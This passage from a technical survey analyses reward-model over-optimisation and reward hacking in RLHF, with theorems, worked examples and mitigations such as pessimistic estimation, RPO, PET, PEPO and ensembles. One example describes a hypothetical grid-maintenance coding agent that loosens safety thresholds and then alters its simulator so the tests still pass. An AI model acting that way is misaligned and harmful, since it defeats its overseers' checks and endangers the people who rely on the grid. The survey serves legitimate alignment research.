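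All of this rests on independence, and a learned reward model gives little reason to expect it. Kwa and colleagues offer a counterexample. True quality follows a standard normal distribution. The error is zero for responses with quality above 1 or below −1, and normal with standard deviation 2 for those in between. The error has a light tail and averages zero at every level of quality. But an extreme score is now far more likely to come from a lucky mediocre response than from a superb one, so selecting for ever higher scores stops improving quality. (They put the limiting average quality at 0. The calculation actually gives 1, because even among the mediocre responses the better ones reach a high score more easily, but the conclusion survives.)

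Over-optimisation gets worse if the largest errors occur on bad responses. Gui and colleagues prove that, with normal errors whose spread depends on quality, best-of-N converges to the quality level where the spread is greatest. Quality adds a fixed amount to a response's score, but a wider spread multiplies every error, which has a larger effect at extreme scores. In their simulations, quality had a standard deviation of 1, and the quality of the selected response fell by as much as 1.94 from its peak, which left best-of-512 worse than choosing at random. In one of the failing cases, the proxy still had a rank accuracy of 0.83.

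Kwa and colleagues found light tails in the open reward models they tested, so they attribute the decline that Gao and colleagues measured to dependence between error and quality, where responses with large errors also tend to have low quality. They concede that OpenAI's reward models may instead have had heavy-tailed errors, or that a better search might find heavy tails in the open models too.

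### Measuring the tails of reward models

Strictly speaking, the scores of a language model's responses cannot be heavy-tailed, because response length is limited, so there are finitely many possible responses and one score is the highest. The practical question is whether a heavy-tailed distribution describes the scores well over the range that matters.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling-7B-alpha, with about 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 responses of up to 133 tokens from a Llama chat model. The smaller model's scores on random text looked roughly normal, as did Starling's on the generated responses. Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. The generated responses are the better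 guide because training doesn't start from a policy that emits random tokens. A search for extreme scores also found no easy exploit.

These tests provide little information about very rare responses. If a flaw affects one response in a million, a sample of 16,000 has a 98% chance of missing it. The power-law example relies only on responses that the reference model produces once in a trillion samples. Gui and colleagues similarly note that in best-of-N sampling, a flaw in the top fraction δ of scores is practically invisible until N reaches about 1/δ, so a curve that rises up to the largest N tested could still fall at larger N.

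More recent measurements also mostly show light tails over the range people can sample. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examined scores from an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model on competition mathematics. In nine further cases chosen to check an earlier finding, the top 20% of scores fitted a normal curve, although that is a broad definition of a tail. The rest of the distribution was lopsided and often had several peaks. Zhang and colleagues note that common open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts, so they had to make the rewards heavy-tailed on purpose to study the failure. In those experiments, a Rényi penalty kept proxy and gold scores better aligned than a KL penalty did.

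*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) reports tails ranging from light to heavy across 500 prompts, which is compatible with Kwa and colleagues' finding despite the apparent disagreement. Hsu, Lei and Chen first rescale scores to lie between 0 and 1, and by a heavy tail they mean many responses close to the maximum. The construction that Kwa and colleagues describe can't work with a score that has a maximum. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) also notes that Kwa and colleagues' tests pool many queries rather than examine one prompt at a time. A pooled sample could look well behaved even if a few prompts had very heavy tails.

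The right thing to measure may be whether the top-scoring responses are good, rather than the shape of the score distribution. This requires knowing which responses are correct. Gui and colleagues checked this for 13 reward models on five kinds of task, using 32 responses per prompt. For each of the 65 combinations, they compared the top four responses with the average response. The top four were worse in six combinations, all in code generation. In one of these, which used a 7-billion-parameter Starling model, picking the highest-scoring of 32 programs gave a correct one 16.5 percentage points less often than picking at random. If this is the model that Kwa and colleagues tested, its light tail evidently didn't prevent the decline.

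They then tried to predict where a smaller N would help. The spread of the top scores did not predict this, scoring 0.36 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The correctness of the top responses in a separate half of the data scored 0.98, but ordinary ranking accuracy scored 0.97, so the case for measuring the tail separately is weaker than the theory suggests. The top four of 32 responses are also far from the extremes that a long training run might reach.

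### Bounded scores and the limits of training

The simplest way to avoid the problem in the heavy-tail theorem is to bound the reward. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) recommends this, using a method that subtracts a reference response's score and passes the result through the sigmoid function σ from the Bradley–Terry model. Even a lead of a million points then gives a reward of no more than 1. A policy 0.00015 nats from the reference can therefore gain less than 0.01 in average reward, so the theorem's construction fails.

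Capping the reward for each response removes the benefit of rare extremes. Kwa and colleagues point out that capping only the average score makes the problem worse, because a policy can then use rare extremes to get close to the maximum with almost no divergence from the starting model. They also warn that some true objectives have heavy tails. Capped rewards would give a trading agent no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

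Bounding doesn't correct the ranking either, so best-of-N returns exactly the same response as before.

Another reply is that the theorem proves only that bad policies exist. Reinforcement learning learns from the responses it samples, and a run that samples 10 million responses from the reference policy has about one chance in 100,000 of including a response that occurs once in a trillion. A policy could still reach such responses gradually, if mildly overrated responses lead to more overrated ones, but it would probably have to move far from the reference policy first. Kwa and colleagues accept much of this. They say that their low-divergence policies are one family of high-scoring policies among others, and they think score and divergence are more likely to grow together during training, which might let quality grow too.

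They are less optimistic when developers hold the divergence fixed, as some training methods do by adjusting β. In their toy model, a policy can vary the quality of its ordinary answers, the frequency of its exploits and the severity of each exploit. It can raise its score within the same divergence limit by making the exploits more severe and reducing divergence elsewhere. Once exploits supply most of the score, giving up some ordinary quality lowers the score less than making exploits rarer. They don't test the model, but it gives a reason why a fixed limit might push a policy towards exploits.

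### An agent that always finds the maximum

Marklund and colleagues assume that training finds the bad policy. Their agent knows how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. True reward always lies between −1 and 1, so it cannot have heavy tails.

One example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its proxy is based on the number of power outages and whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then modifies the simulator so that the tests still pass. An agent acting at random would be very unlikely to do either.

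The theorem gives a minimum for the information that a safe proxy must contain about the true reward. In bits, the proxy needs at least

(1/p) · KL(v ‖ u)

Here v is the average true reward that counts as safe, and u is slightly above what an agent would achieve by optimising an arbitrary reward. KL(v ‖ u) is the KL divergence from a coin flip with probability u of heads to one with probability v. The chance that a capable agent could bring about the easiest outcome if it tried, averaged over possible environments, is p.

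The factor 1/p arises because the designer must specify the proxy without knowing which outcomes will be attainable. Suppose outcomes fall into a thousand groups, and only one group will turn out to be attainable. The agent will choose the top-scoring outcome in that group, so a safe proxy has to give a good outcome the top score in nearly every group. This takes roughly a thousand times as much information as identifying one good outcome.

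With v = 0.5 and u = 0.01, the KL term is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits. Each recorded comparison supplies at most one bit, so this would take over two billion comparisons. Aouad and colleagues' largest data set has 300,000. Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger figures for the coding agent, assuming that specifying even one outcome might take terabytes.

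Like Aouad and colleagues' data ceiling, these figures depend heavily on the drastic assumption that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. A second theorem allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes, where p is the chance of reaching the easiest group. The paper argues that p could still be tiny if all the outcomes in a group tend to be possible or impossible together. That seems doubtful for broad groups. An agent may be unable to produce one exact sequence of events on the grid, but in most environments it could find some way to keep the power on. If p were 0.5, the minimum would fall to about 5 bits. The theorem would then no longer show that a modest proxy is dangerous, though it wouldn't guarantee that one is safe.

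Optimising an informative proxy can be worse than acting in ignorance. Optimising the correct posterior mean can't make the best attainable outcome worse, but this proxy omits the designer's knowledge that undirected behaviour usually does little harm in the world as it is. An agent that looks only at the proxy will therefore abandon ordinary behaviour for a tiny gain in score.

A KL penalty restores some of that knowledge. Marklund and colleagues analyse an agent that maximises its proxy reward minus a penalty for diverging from a mixture of the best uninformed policies. They prove that, as long as some of those policies may turn out better than others, even a proxy with very little information can yield an average true reward above the uninformed level at some penalty strength. They call this Goldilocks' Law. In the proof, they choose a suitable proxy and penalty strength together, so the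 result doesn't help a developer find the right β for a given reward model.

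## Pessimistic estimation from logged comparisons

A KL penalty charges a policy for leaving its starting point, whether or not annotators have judged responses like the new ones. A pessimistic estimate charges for missing evidence instead. Suppose a developer has to choose between two styles of answer using old ratings between 0 and 1. Style A averages 0.60 over 10,000 ratings, and style B averages 0.75 over 4. If the n ratings of a style are independent, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound that is correct at least 95% of the time:

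average − √(log 20 / (2n))

The bound is 0.59 for A and 0.14 for B, so a pessimistic rule picks A.

If B is worth 0.75, choosing A loses 0.15 on every answer. About 57 ratings with the same average would have lifted B's lower bound above A's, but the log is fixed, and a policy that always answers in style A will never produce more ratings of B. Bias causes a different kind of loss. If A's raters all rated it 0.20 too high, A is really worth 0.40 and the lower bound of 0.59 is wrong. Another 90,000 ratings from the same people would only move the bound closer to 0.60.

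The case for pessimism gets stronger as the number of options grows. If we add 1,000 rare styles, each with four yes-or-no ratings and a true value of 0.50, about 60 of them will get a perfect record by luck. Anyone who picks the style with the highest average will choose one of those, expecting 1.00 and getting 0.50. A pessimistic rule still picks A, even with ranges wide enough to hold for every style at once.

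### An older version for recorded clicks

Swaminathan and Joachims worked out a version of this idea in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2015), for systems such as search engines and ad servers. Their logs contain the context x, the system's choice y, a score for that choice, and the probability p with which the old system made it. To estimate how a new policy would have done, they multiply each score by π(y | x)/p, so that choices the new policy favours count for more. They cap very large weights. In terms of reward, they then look for the policy with the highest value of

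average weighted reward − k · √(V/n)

where V is the variance of the weighted rewards, n is the number of records and k sets the degree of caution.

The variance term acts as a confidence bound. With 1,000 records in which half of all choices succeed, a policy identical to the old policy has an estimated reward of about 0.50, with a standard error of 0.016. A policy that always makes a choice the old policy made 1% of the time relies on about ten records, each with a weight of 100, and its standard error is 0.22. It therefore needs a much higher estimated reward to be chosen.

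This method doesn't use a reward model, so it can't be affected by a reward model's errors. But it needs an absolute score for each response and the old system's probability of producing that response, and preference data usually include neither.

### A confidence region for the reward model

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, carried pessimism over to comparisons. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features:

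r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y)

Here φ(x, y) is a list of d numbers describing the prompt and response, such as the output of a language model with its last layer removed, and θ is a list of d weights. φ stays fixed, so only the weights need learning.

The first step is the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit, also called the maximum-likelihood fit, which gives estimated weights θ̂.

The second step works out how wrong θ̂ might be. Let u be the difference between the features of the two responses in a comparison, and let S be the average of the matrix u uᵀ over all M comparisons. Leaving out a small term that keeps S invertible, Zhu and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true weights θ* satisfy

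√((θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ S (θ̂ − θ*)) ≤ ρ, where ρ = (c/γ) · √((d + log(1/δ)) / M)

and c is a constant. The weights that satisfy this inequality form an ellipsoid around θ̂, which serves as the uncertainty set. It is narrow in directions where many comparisons differ and wide where few do. If 9,900 comparisons isolate one feature and 100 isolate another, the range for the second weight is about ten times as wide.

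The factor γ is the smallest slope of the sigmoid over the range of possible score gaps. It is 0.20 if two responses can differ by at most 1 point, but 0.0066 if they can differ by up to 5 points, which makes the ellipsoid 30 times as wide. The ellipsoid widens because almost every annotator chooses the better response when the gap is large, so it is hard to tell from the votes how large the gap is.

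In the third step, each policy gets the lowest value that any weights in the ellipsoid allow. If φ̄ is the average of the features of the policy's responses, that value is

θ̂ · (φ̄ − v) − ρ · √((φ̄ − v)ᵀ S⁻¹ (φ̄ − v))

The first part of the formula is the ordinary estimate, and the second is a deduction for uncertainty. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so the formula measures a policy's value relative to a baseline, the vector v. The last step is to choose the policy with the highest pessimistic value.

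The formula applies the worst case once to the whole policy rather than separately to each response. This is less severe because the same weights must apply to every response, and weights that make some responses look bad may make others look good.

### Four responses and one unlucky vote

Zhu and colleagues construct an example in which the plain fit can fail. It has one prompt, four responses and true weights of −1, 0.1 and 0.9.

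| Response | Features | True reward | Comparisons it appears in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | M − 1 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | M |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0 |

All but one of the comparisons are between responses 1 and 2, the two bad ones. The other compares response 2 with response 3. Response 3 is one point better, but under the Bradley–Terry model response 2 still has a 27% chance of winning. If response 2 wins, the only evidence about the first feature is misleading, so the fitted model gives that feature a positive weight and scores responses 1 and 2 above the others. A policy that picks the highest-scoring response then loses at least a point.

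The average loss is therefore at least 0.26, however large M is. The bound in the theorem is only 0.1. With millions more comparisons between responses 1 and 2, the reward model would predict held-out votes almost as well as possible, but it would still fail 27% of the time.

With response 3 as the baseline, the pessimistic formula makes a large deduction from the values of responses 1 and 2, because they depend on the weight of the first feature, which is estimated from only one comparison. This deduction doesn't shrink as M grows. The value of response 4 depends only on the weight of the second feature, which is estimated from nearly all the comparisons, so with 10,000 comparisons its deduction is about a hundredth as large. The rule therefore chooses response 4, or response 3 if the second weight is still too uncertain, and loses at most 0.1 either way.

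But the choice of baseline matters more than the paper suggests. Zhu and colleagues recommend, as a rule of thumb, the most common feature vector in the data, which here is response 2. Relative to response 2, the two bad responses are well measured, and everything known about responses 3 and 4 comes from a single vote. The pessimistic rule then chooses response 1 or 2 and loses about a point, even if that vote was correct. Because the rule falls back on the baseline, the baseline has to be a good response as well as one that is common in the data.

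### Covering one policy or all of them

The guarantee has the same logic as in the choice between familiar and rare styles in the first section. If the ellipsoid contains the true weights, the chosen policy falls short of the best policy by at most

2ρ · √((φ̄* − v)ᵀ S⁻¹ (φ̄* − v))

where φ̄* is the average of the best policy's features. The square root is the coverage term. It is small if the comparisons measured the features that separate the best policy from the baseline. The same bound holds against any other policy, with that policy's features in place of φ̄*, so if the data don't cover the best policy, the result will still be nearly as good as the best one they do cover.

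For a fixed coverage term, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√M, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no other method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case over problems with a bounded coverage term.

The bound does not include the features of poor policies. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) treat this as the sign that a method avoids over-optimisation. They use the coverage measure C from the first section, but replace π0 with π_data, the policy that generated the logged responses.

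A guarantee with single-policy coverage depends on C only for the policy one hopes to match, while one with all-policy coverage depends on the largest C that any policy could have. Suppose π_data gives a useless response one time in a million. A policy that always gives that response has a C of a million, so the all-policy figure is at least that large, even though a good policy might have a C of 2. The known guarantees for DPO depend on all-policy coverage. They give only an upper limit on the loss, so this dependence alone doesn't prove that DPO fails, but the four-response example shows that the plain fit can fail when the best response is well covered and others are not.

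### What the theorem takes for granted

The guarantee assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features, that annotators choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, and that the data cover a good policy.

In the example, the pessimistic rule recommended response 4, which nobody had judged. The recommendation relies on the assumption that the second feature adds the same amount to every response. If that feature helps when combined with the first but does harm alone, response 4 could be terrible, and the ellipsoid would not reflect this. Adding comparisons between responses 1 and 2 would shrink the deduction for response 4 further.

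Real reward models are neural networks whose features change during training. Zhu and colleagues extend their error bound to curved reward functions, but the bound then includes a term that depends on the curvature and does not shrink as M grows. They leave open how to remove this term. They also concede that their algorithm may not be directly usable with a neural network, because the ellipsoid no longer has a simple formula.

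The second assumption fails when annotators share a bias, such as the preference for flattery discussed earlier. The ellipsoid then shrinks around the wrong weights as comparisons accumulate.

Poor coverage is the mildest of the three failures because it makes the deduction large, and developers who compute the deduction can see that the data don't support the policy.

### Turning a worst case into an imitation loss

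Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, found a way to be pessimistic without computing an ellipsoid. Instead of drawing a boundary around the plausible reward models, they let every model compete and count its poor fit against it. Let L(r) be the average Bradley–Terry loss of a reward model r on the comparisons. The worst case for a policy π is the minimum, over all r, of

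η · [average of r under π − average of r under a baseline policy − β · KL(π ‖ π0)] + L(r)

The minimising reward model gives π a low score relative to the baseline while still fitting the votes reasonably well. A larger η makes the procedure more pessimistic because it puts more weight on lowering π's score relative to fitting the votes.

Searching over policies and reward models at once would be slow and unstable, but the problem reduces to an ordinary training loss:

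1. The original problem is to find the policy whose worst case is best. Under a convexity condition, one can swap the order, choosing the reward model first and then the best policy for it.
2. For a given reward model, the best policy follows the formula in the previous section. Rearranging it gives r = β log(π/π0) + β log Z, so the policy itself can stand in for the reward model.
3. For this policy, the average reward minus the KL penalty equals β log Z. Subtracting the baseline's reward cancels the term in Z. Apart from a constant, what remains is −β log π(y | x), averaged over the baseline's responses.

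The resulting loss is

DPO loss + ηβ · (average of −log π(y | x) over the baseline's responses)

The second term is the standard loss for training a model to imitate text. In their experiments, Liu and colleagues use the data set's preferred responses as the baseline, so the policy learns both to rank each preferred response above the rejected one and to keep producing it. They call the method Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO).

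They illustrate it with three responses worth 1, 0.5 and 0, and a single comparison that the best one won against the middle one. DPO's loss leaves the policy undetermined, as in the earlier example of an answer that nobody saw, because the loss is lowest whenever the middle response has zero probability, however the probability is split between the other two. With the imitation term added, all the probability goes to the best response. Increasing the KL coefficient β wouldn't do this, because in DPO β changes how strongly each comparison counts, while the imitation term changes the direction in which the weights move.

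The worst-case search now amounts to trusting the preferred responses, which is reasonable when they are good. If both responses in a comparison are bad, the policy learns to imitate the less bad one, much as the pessimistic rule with the wrong baseline kept to responses 1 and 2.

The theorem has the same form as that of Zhu and colleagues, with a loss that shrinks in proportion to 1/√M and depends on how well the data cover the policy one wants to match. The true reward need not be linear, but it must belong to the class of models considered. The swap in the first step also needs a condition that holds for convex classes, where the average of any two reward models is also in the class. Networks of a fixed size generally don't meet this condition, so the link between the theorem and the training loss is weaker in practice than in theory.

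The constants are also very large. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the bound contains the factor (1 + e^R)². Guaranteeing a loss below a tenth of the reward range takes about 86,000 comparisons for R = 1 and about nine billion for R = 5, even with a coverage coefficient of 1, no penalty for divergence and the smallest possible class of models. Barla and colleagues cite a conjecture that exponential dependence on R is unavoidable when the data are fixed. The theorem is therefore more useful for explaining what kind of coverage matters than for certifying any particular model.

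The experimental gains are modest. Liu and colleagues trained two models of around 7 billion parameters and, for each, had GPT-4 compare RPO's answers with DPO's on 150 prompts. RPO won 56% of the comparisons for one model and 54% for the other. The standard error is about 4 percentage points, so neither result is clearly different from an even split. On the 805 questions of AlpacaEval 2.0, RPO's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 was 23.3% compared with 21.2% for DPO on the first model, and 15.5% compared with 15.4% on the second. The preferred responses also stayed more probable during training than they did under DPO, but this is weak evidence against over-optimisation because RPO's extra term directly rewards making them more probable.

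### Lowering the scores of the best samples

In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) make the reward model itself pessimistic. They argue that a KL penalty penalises some policies too little and others too much, since a policy can move far from the reference policy and still be good. Their method, PET, takes a conventionally trained reward model and makes it more pessimistic before policy training starts.

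Each round of PET draws several responses to a prompt from a starting policy and picks the one that the current reward model scores highest. It then adjusts the reward model to lower that response's score relative to responses from a reference policy. The adjustment also includes the Bradley–Terry loss on the original comparisons, which limits how far a score can fall when those comparisons support it. Over many rounds, responses that score well without support from the data lose their advantage.

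Using best-of-N here avoids the instability of training two networks against each other. Among all the policies that best-of-N can produce with some reward model, the one that uses r itself gets the highest average score under r. The inner search for the best policy therefore needs no training, and training updates only the reward model.

Xu and colleagues tested PET on summaries of Reddit posts, with models of 1 billion parameters and N = 64 in the main runs. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model judged whether each summary was better than one written by a person. The starting policy won 25.6% of the time. Best-of-64 sampling won 32.0% of the time with the ordinary reward model and 39.2% with the PET model. PET also had the higher win rate with 16, 32 and 128 samples. The ordinary model's win rate didn't fall over that range, so in this test PET improved the ranking of responses rather than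 preventing a decline.

Training a policy by reinforcement learning was a harder test:

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| PET | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |
| PET | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |

Without a penalty, the ordinary reward model led to severe over-optimisation and PET prevented it. This is good evidence that the adjusted scores remain reliable far from the starting policy. PET can replace the usual penalty, but on this task PET without the penalty did only 0.6 percentage points better than the ordinary reward model with it.

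PET did better at writing positive film reviews, scoring 98.3 compared with 95.0 for DPO and 91.8 for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The model that supplied the preference labels also measured the outcome, so this test, like Gao and colleagues' experiments with a synthetic judge, can't show the effect of biased labels. RPO did worse than plain DPO on both tasks. It won 34.0% of comparisons against human summaries, while DPO won 38.8%. That conflicts with the small advantage Liu and colleagues reported for RPO, although the models here were much smaller.

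PET's theorem again assumes that the true reward belongs to the class of models and that votes follow the Bradley–Terry model. Its guarantee is relative only to other best-of-N policies that the data cover, so it applies to the best-of-64 experiment but not to the policies in the table.

### When the source of the responses is unknown

RPO's guarantee requires a baseline policy that the logged responses cover, and χPO, another pessimistic variant of DPO, assumes that the reference policy generated those responses. Both conditions are often hard to check. For example, UltraFeedback, a popular preference data set, contains responses from many models, including GPT-4, and outside developers can't look up the probabilities those models assigned to them.

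Barla and colleagues propose a version of DPO, called PEPO, that does without this information. It splits the comparisons into L separate parts and trains one policy on each, with a slightly altered DPO loss that leads to smaller estimated gaps in reward. It then combines the policies by giving each response a probability proportional to the lowest one that any of them assigns, after a correction that puts them on a common scale. A response needs support from every part of the data to remain likely. (A later section takes up disagreement between models as a measure of uncertainty.)

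The system draws exact samples from the combination by sampling a response from one of the policies and keeping it with a probability that depends on how much less likely it is under the other policies. The more the policies disagree, the more attempts this takes. Barla and colleagues used a faster approximation for their larger experiments, which takes the minimum one token at a time.

They prove that the loss depends on single-policy coverage, without requiring any knowledge of π_data. The proof works only in a tabular setting, where prompts and responses form finite lists and nothing learned about one response carries over to another. The number of comparisons required grows with the number of prompts times the square of the number of responses, which is a factor of one million for one prompt and 1,000 responses. In that case, the theorem also requires at least 59 policies at 95% confidence,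 while the experiments worked best with two or three.

The experiments are still encouraging. DPO's win rate against the initial model rose during the first few passes through the data and then fell sharply, while PEPO's rose and levelled off. The best version of DPO was not the one with the lowest loss on held-out comparisons. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, PEPO won 76.1% of comparisons with the initial model, χPO won 70.7%, and DPO with an imitation loss won 69.7%. On a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the figures were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%. The standard errors were below 2 points, so the differences are unlikely to be due to the choice of prompts, but they compare each method at its best pass rather than at a fixed stopping point. Barla and colleagues say the main open problem is extending their guarantee to general classes of models.

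### How large coverage terms become

Developers rarely know whether their data cover a good policy. A simple inequality gives an idea of the size of C when it is measured against the reference policy. The average of a ratio is never smaller than the exponential of its average logarithm, so

C ≥ exp(KL(π ‖ π0))

The policy that Xu and colleagues trained with an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty had moved 9.2 nats, so its C was at least 9,900. The PET policy, at 114 nats, had a C of more than 10⁴⁹. A guarantee that multiplies the loss by either number, or even by its square root, rules out no possible outcome. Best-of-64 has a much smaller C, at most 64, because it can't make any response more than 64 times as likely.

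Yet the PET policy wrote good summaries. Much of its divergence may have come from changes in wording that don't affect quality, all of which C counts. Coverage terms based on features can be far smaller. In the four-response example, response 4 never appears in the data, so a policy that always gives it has an infinite C, but its feature-based term is close to 1. The smaller term requires a stronger assumption about how rewards generalise. For language models, that assumption is hard to check, but a guarantee that counts every response separately is usually too loose to be informative.

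### When caution isn't needed

Rules other than pessimism can be defended even when the records were made honestly. In *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2021), Xiao, Wu and colleagues studied rules for choosing among a finite number of options using a fixed set of records. The rules either add a bonus for uncertainty, subtract a penalty for it, or use the plain average. All three kinds are minimax optimal, meaning that none can improve on the others' worst-case loss by more than a constant factor.

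Styles A and B show why. Suppose A is worth 0.60. If B is worth 0.90, the pessimistic choice, A, loses 0.30. If B is worth 0.30, choosing B loses 0.30. Four ratings can't reliably distinguish these cases, so every rule does badly in at least one of them. This doesn't contradict Zhu and colleagues, who consider only problems where the data cover the best policy well. That restriction largely rules out the first case, so pessimism does better. Xiao and colleagues themselves justify pessimism with a different criterion, which sets a lower standard for a rule when the value of the best option is hard to estimate from the log. Whether to be pessimistic therefore depends on whether good responses are likely to be common in the log. They probably are if a competent model wrote the responses, but this is less likely if the aim is to find answers better than any so far.

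Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove a stronger result for training with a KL penalty in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*. They show that developers can use the fitted estimate with no deduction for uncertainty and still match the best known rates for pessimistic methods. "Greedy" here means trusting the estimate, and the policy still chooses among responses at random.

This follows from the formula for the best penalised policy, which multiplies the reference policy's probabilities by exp(r/β) and then normalises them. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this factor can't exceed exp(1/β), and every policy that could be optimal gives each response a probability within a factor of exp(1/β) of the reference policy's. Any two such policies then differ by a factor of at most exp(2/β), so data that cover one also cover the others to within a fixed factor. This limits the difference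 between single-policy and all-policy coverage, which is the difference pessimism is meant to address.

The penalty also keeps the loss from small errors low. When errors are small relative to β, the loss is roughly the variance of the error divided by 2β. With β = 0.5, an error with a standard deviation of 0.1 causes a loss of about 0.01 points, and halving the error cuts the loss to a quarter. Since estimation errors shrink like 1/√M, the loss shrinks like 1/M, faster than it would without a penalty.

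The result assumes that the model class contains the true preferences, so it protects against biased labels no better than pessimism does. The data must still cover the best penalised policy. The four-response example fails this condition as M grows, because all the evidence about the two good responses comes from a single comparison.

A weak penalty makes the guarantee much less useful. Wu and colleagues' bound for the case where developers collect new comparisons during training contains the factor exp(1/β), which is 7.4 for β = 0.5 and about 485 million for β = 0.05. A strong penalty keeps the factor small but lowers the standard, because the theorem defines loss relative to the best policy under the penalty. If the reference policy gives two responses equally often and one is a point better, the best penalised policy with β = 2 still gives the worse one 38% of the time.

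## Reward-model ensembles as a measure of uncertainty

The confidence ellipsoid that Zhu and colleagues use is impractical for a large neural network because its matrix has a row and a column for every weight it covers, or 10¹⁸ entries for a billion weights. Developers need a less computationally demanding way to find out which scores the data leave uncertain.

One way to estimate uncertainty is to train the reward model several times. Each run uses a different random seed and sees the comparisons in a different order, so it ends with different weights. The models should agree on scores that the comparisons determine, but may disagree on others, which depend partly on the randomness in training. Researchers call the group an ensemble and use the spread of its scores in place of the width of the uncertainty set.

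An ensemble is a rough substitute for the ellipsoid because it contains only a few of the sets of weights that fit the votes well enough, while the ellipsoid contains all of them. If a fifth of all possible training runs would produce a model that gives a particular bad response a low score, an ensemble of five will contain no such model about a third of the time.

### Three ways to combine the scores

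In an early study of this idea for language models, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for turning the scores R₁, …, R_k of k reward models into one reward:

- Mean: (1/k) Σ Rᵢ
- Minimum: the lowest Rᵢ
- Mean minus a multiple of the variance: mean − λ · (1/k) Σ (Rᵢ − mean)²

Suppose three models score one response 2, 2 and −1, and all three give another response 0.8. The first response has a mean of 1, a minimum of −1 and a variance of 2, so the variance rule with λ = 0.5 gives it 0. The second scores 0.8 under all three rules. The response on which the models disagree therefore ranks higher under the mean, but lower under the minimum and the variance rule.

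The mean of the ensemble's scores isn't pessimistic, because a policy can raise it by producing responses that just one model greatly overrates. If the minimum is used instead, a bad response scores highly only when every model overrates it. The drawback is that a good response gets a low score if even one model underrates it.

Taking the minimum also requires the models' scores to be on a common scale. The Bradley–Terry loss determines only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so one model might place all its scores for that prompt 100 points below the other models'. The minimum would then always come from that model. The offset would not change how the mean ranks the responses, since it is the same for all of them. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) avoids the problem with the minimum by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores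 in each comparison, which pulls every model's scores towards zero.

### Models that differ only by chance

Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with open models. A 7-billion-parameter reward model served as the judge and labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. The proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters, and the policy had 1.4 billion. Each ensemble had five proxies trained on identical data. They differed only in the random seed, which set the starting values of the final scoring layer and the order of the data. In one version of the data, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

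The best-of-N experiments used up to 12,500 samples, a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats. With 44-million-parameter proxies, the ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than the average single model's when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy. The gold score never declined under the minimum or the variance rule, but it did under the mean when the labels were noisy.

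Over-optimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance rule reduced it but didn't stop it. Adding a small penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, stopped it without noticeably lowering the gold score. A single reward model trained on noisy labels required a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered quality considerably.

This difference between the methods is to be expected, since reinforcement learning can move further from familiar responses, and the comparisons used to train all five models may include few examples of the unfamiliar ones.

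Coste and colleagues also tracked disagreement during reinforcement learning. With noisy labels, the variance between the five models grew about 2.5-fold when the policy optimised their mean, but only by about 20% under the variance rule with λ = 0.1. So the penalty kept the policy where the models agreed. Models can agree and still be wrong, but the gold scores suggest these were mostly right there.

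An ensemble of four reward models did noticeably better than one of three, and a fifth model added little. The gains persisted when the reward model was nearly as large as the policy, so ensembles weren't just compensating for very small reward models.

But this was a favourable test. Like Gao and colleagues' original, it had no place for an annotator bias that every model learns.

### Varying the pretraining

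Eisenstein and colleagues at Google, using human judgements for two of their three tasks, asked whether changing the random seed makes reward models different enough for their disagreement to indicate uncertainty. A reward model usually starts as a pretrained language model and gets much of its knowledge from pretraining. Five copies of the same pretrained model may therefore share the same gaps in knowledge, even if they are trained on the comparisons in different orders.

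To test this, the researchers pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five models at each size differed only in the seed, which controlled the starting weights and the sample of text. The researchers then fine-tuned each model five times per task, giving 25 reward models for each task and size.

On familiar data, the 25 models performed almost identically. At the largest size, they predicted human choices between summaries with an average accuracy of 71.4% and a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Yet when two models with different pretraining scored the same 16 summaries, their top choices differed more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining scored each other's top choices much too highly. An ensemble built from one pretrained model would therefore have understated the uncertainty, and a check on held-out comparisons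 wouldn't have revealed this.

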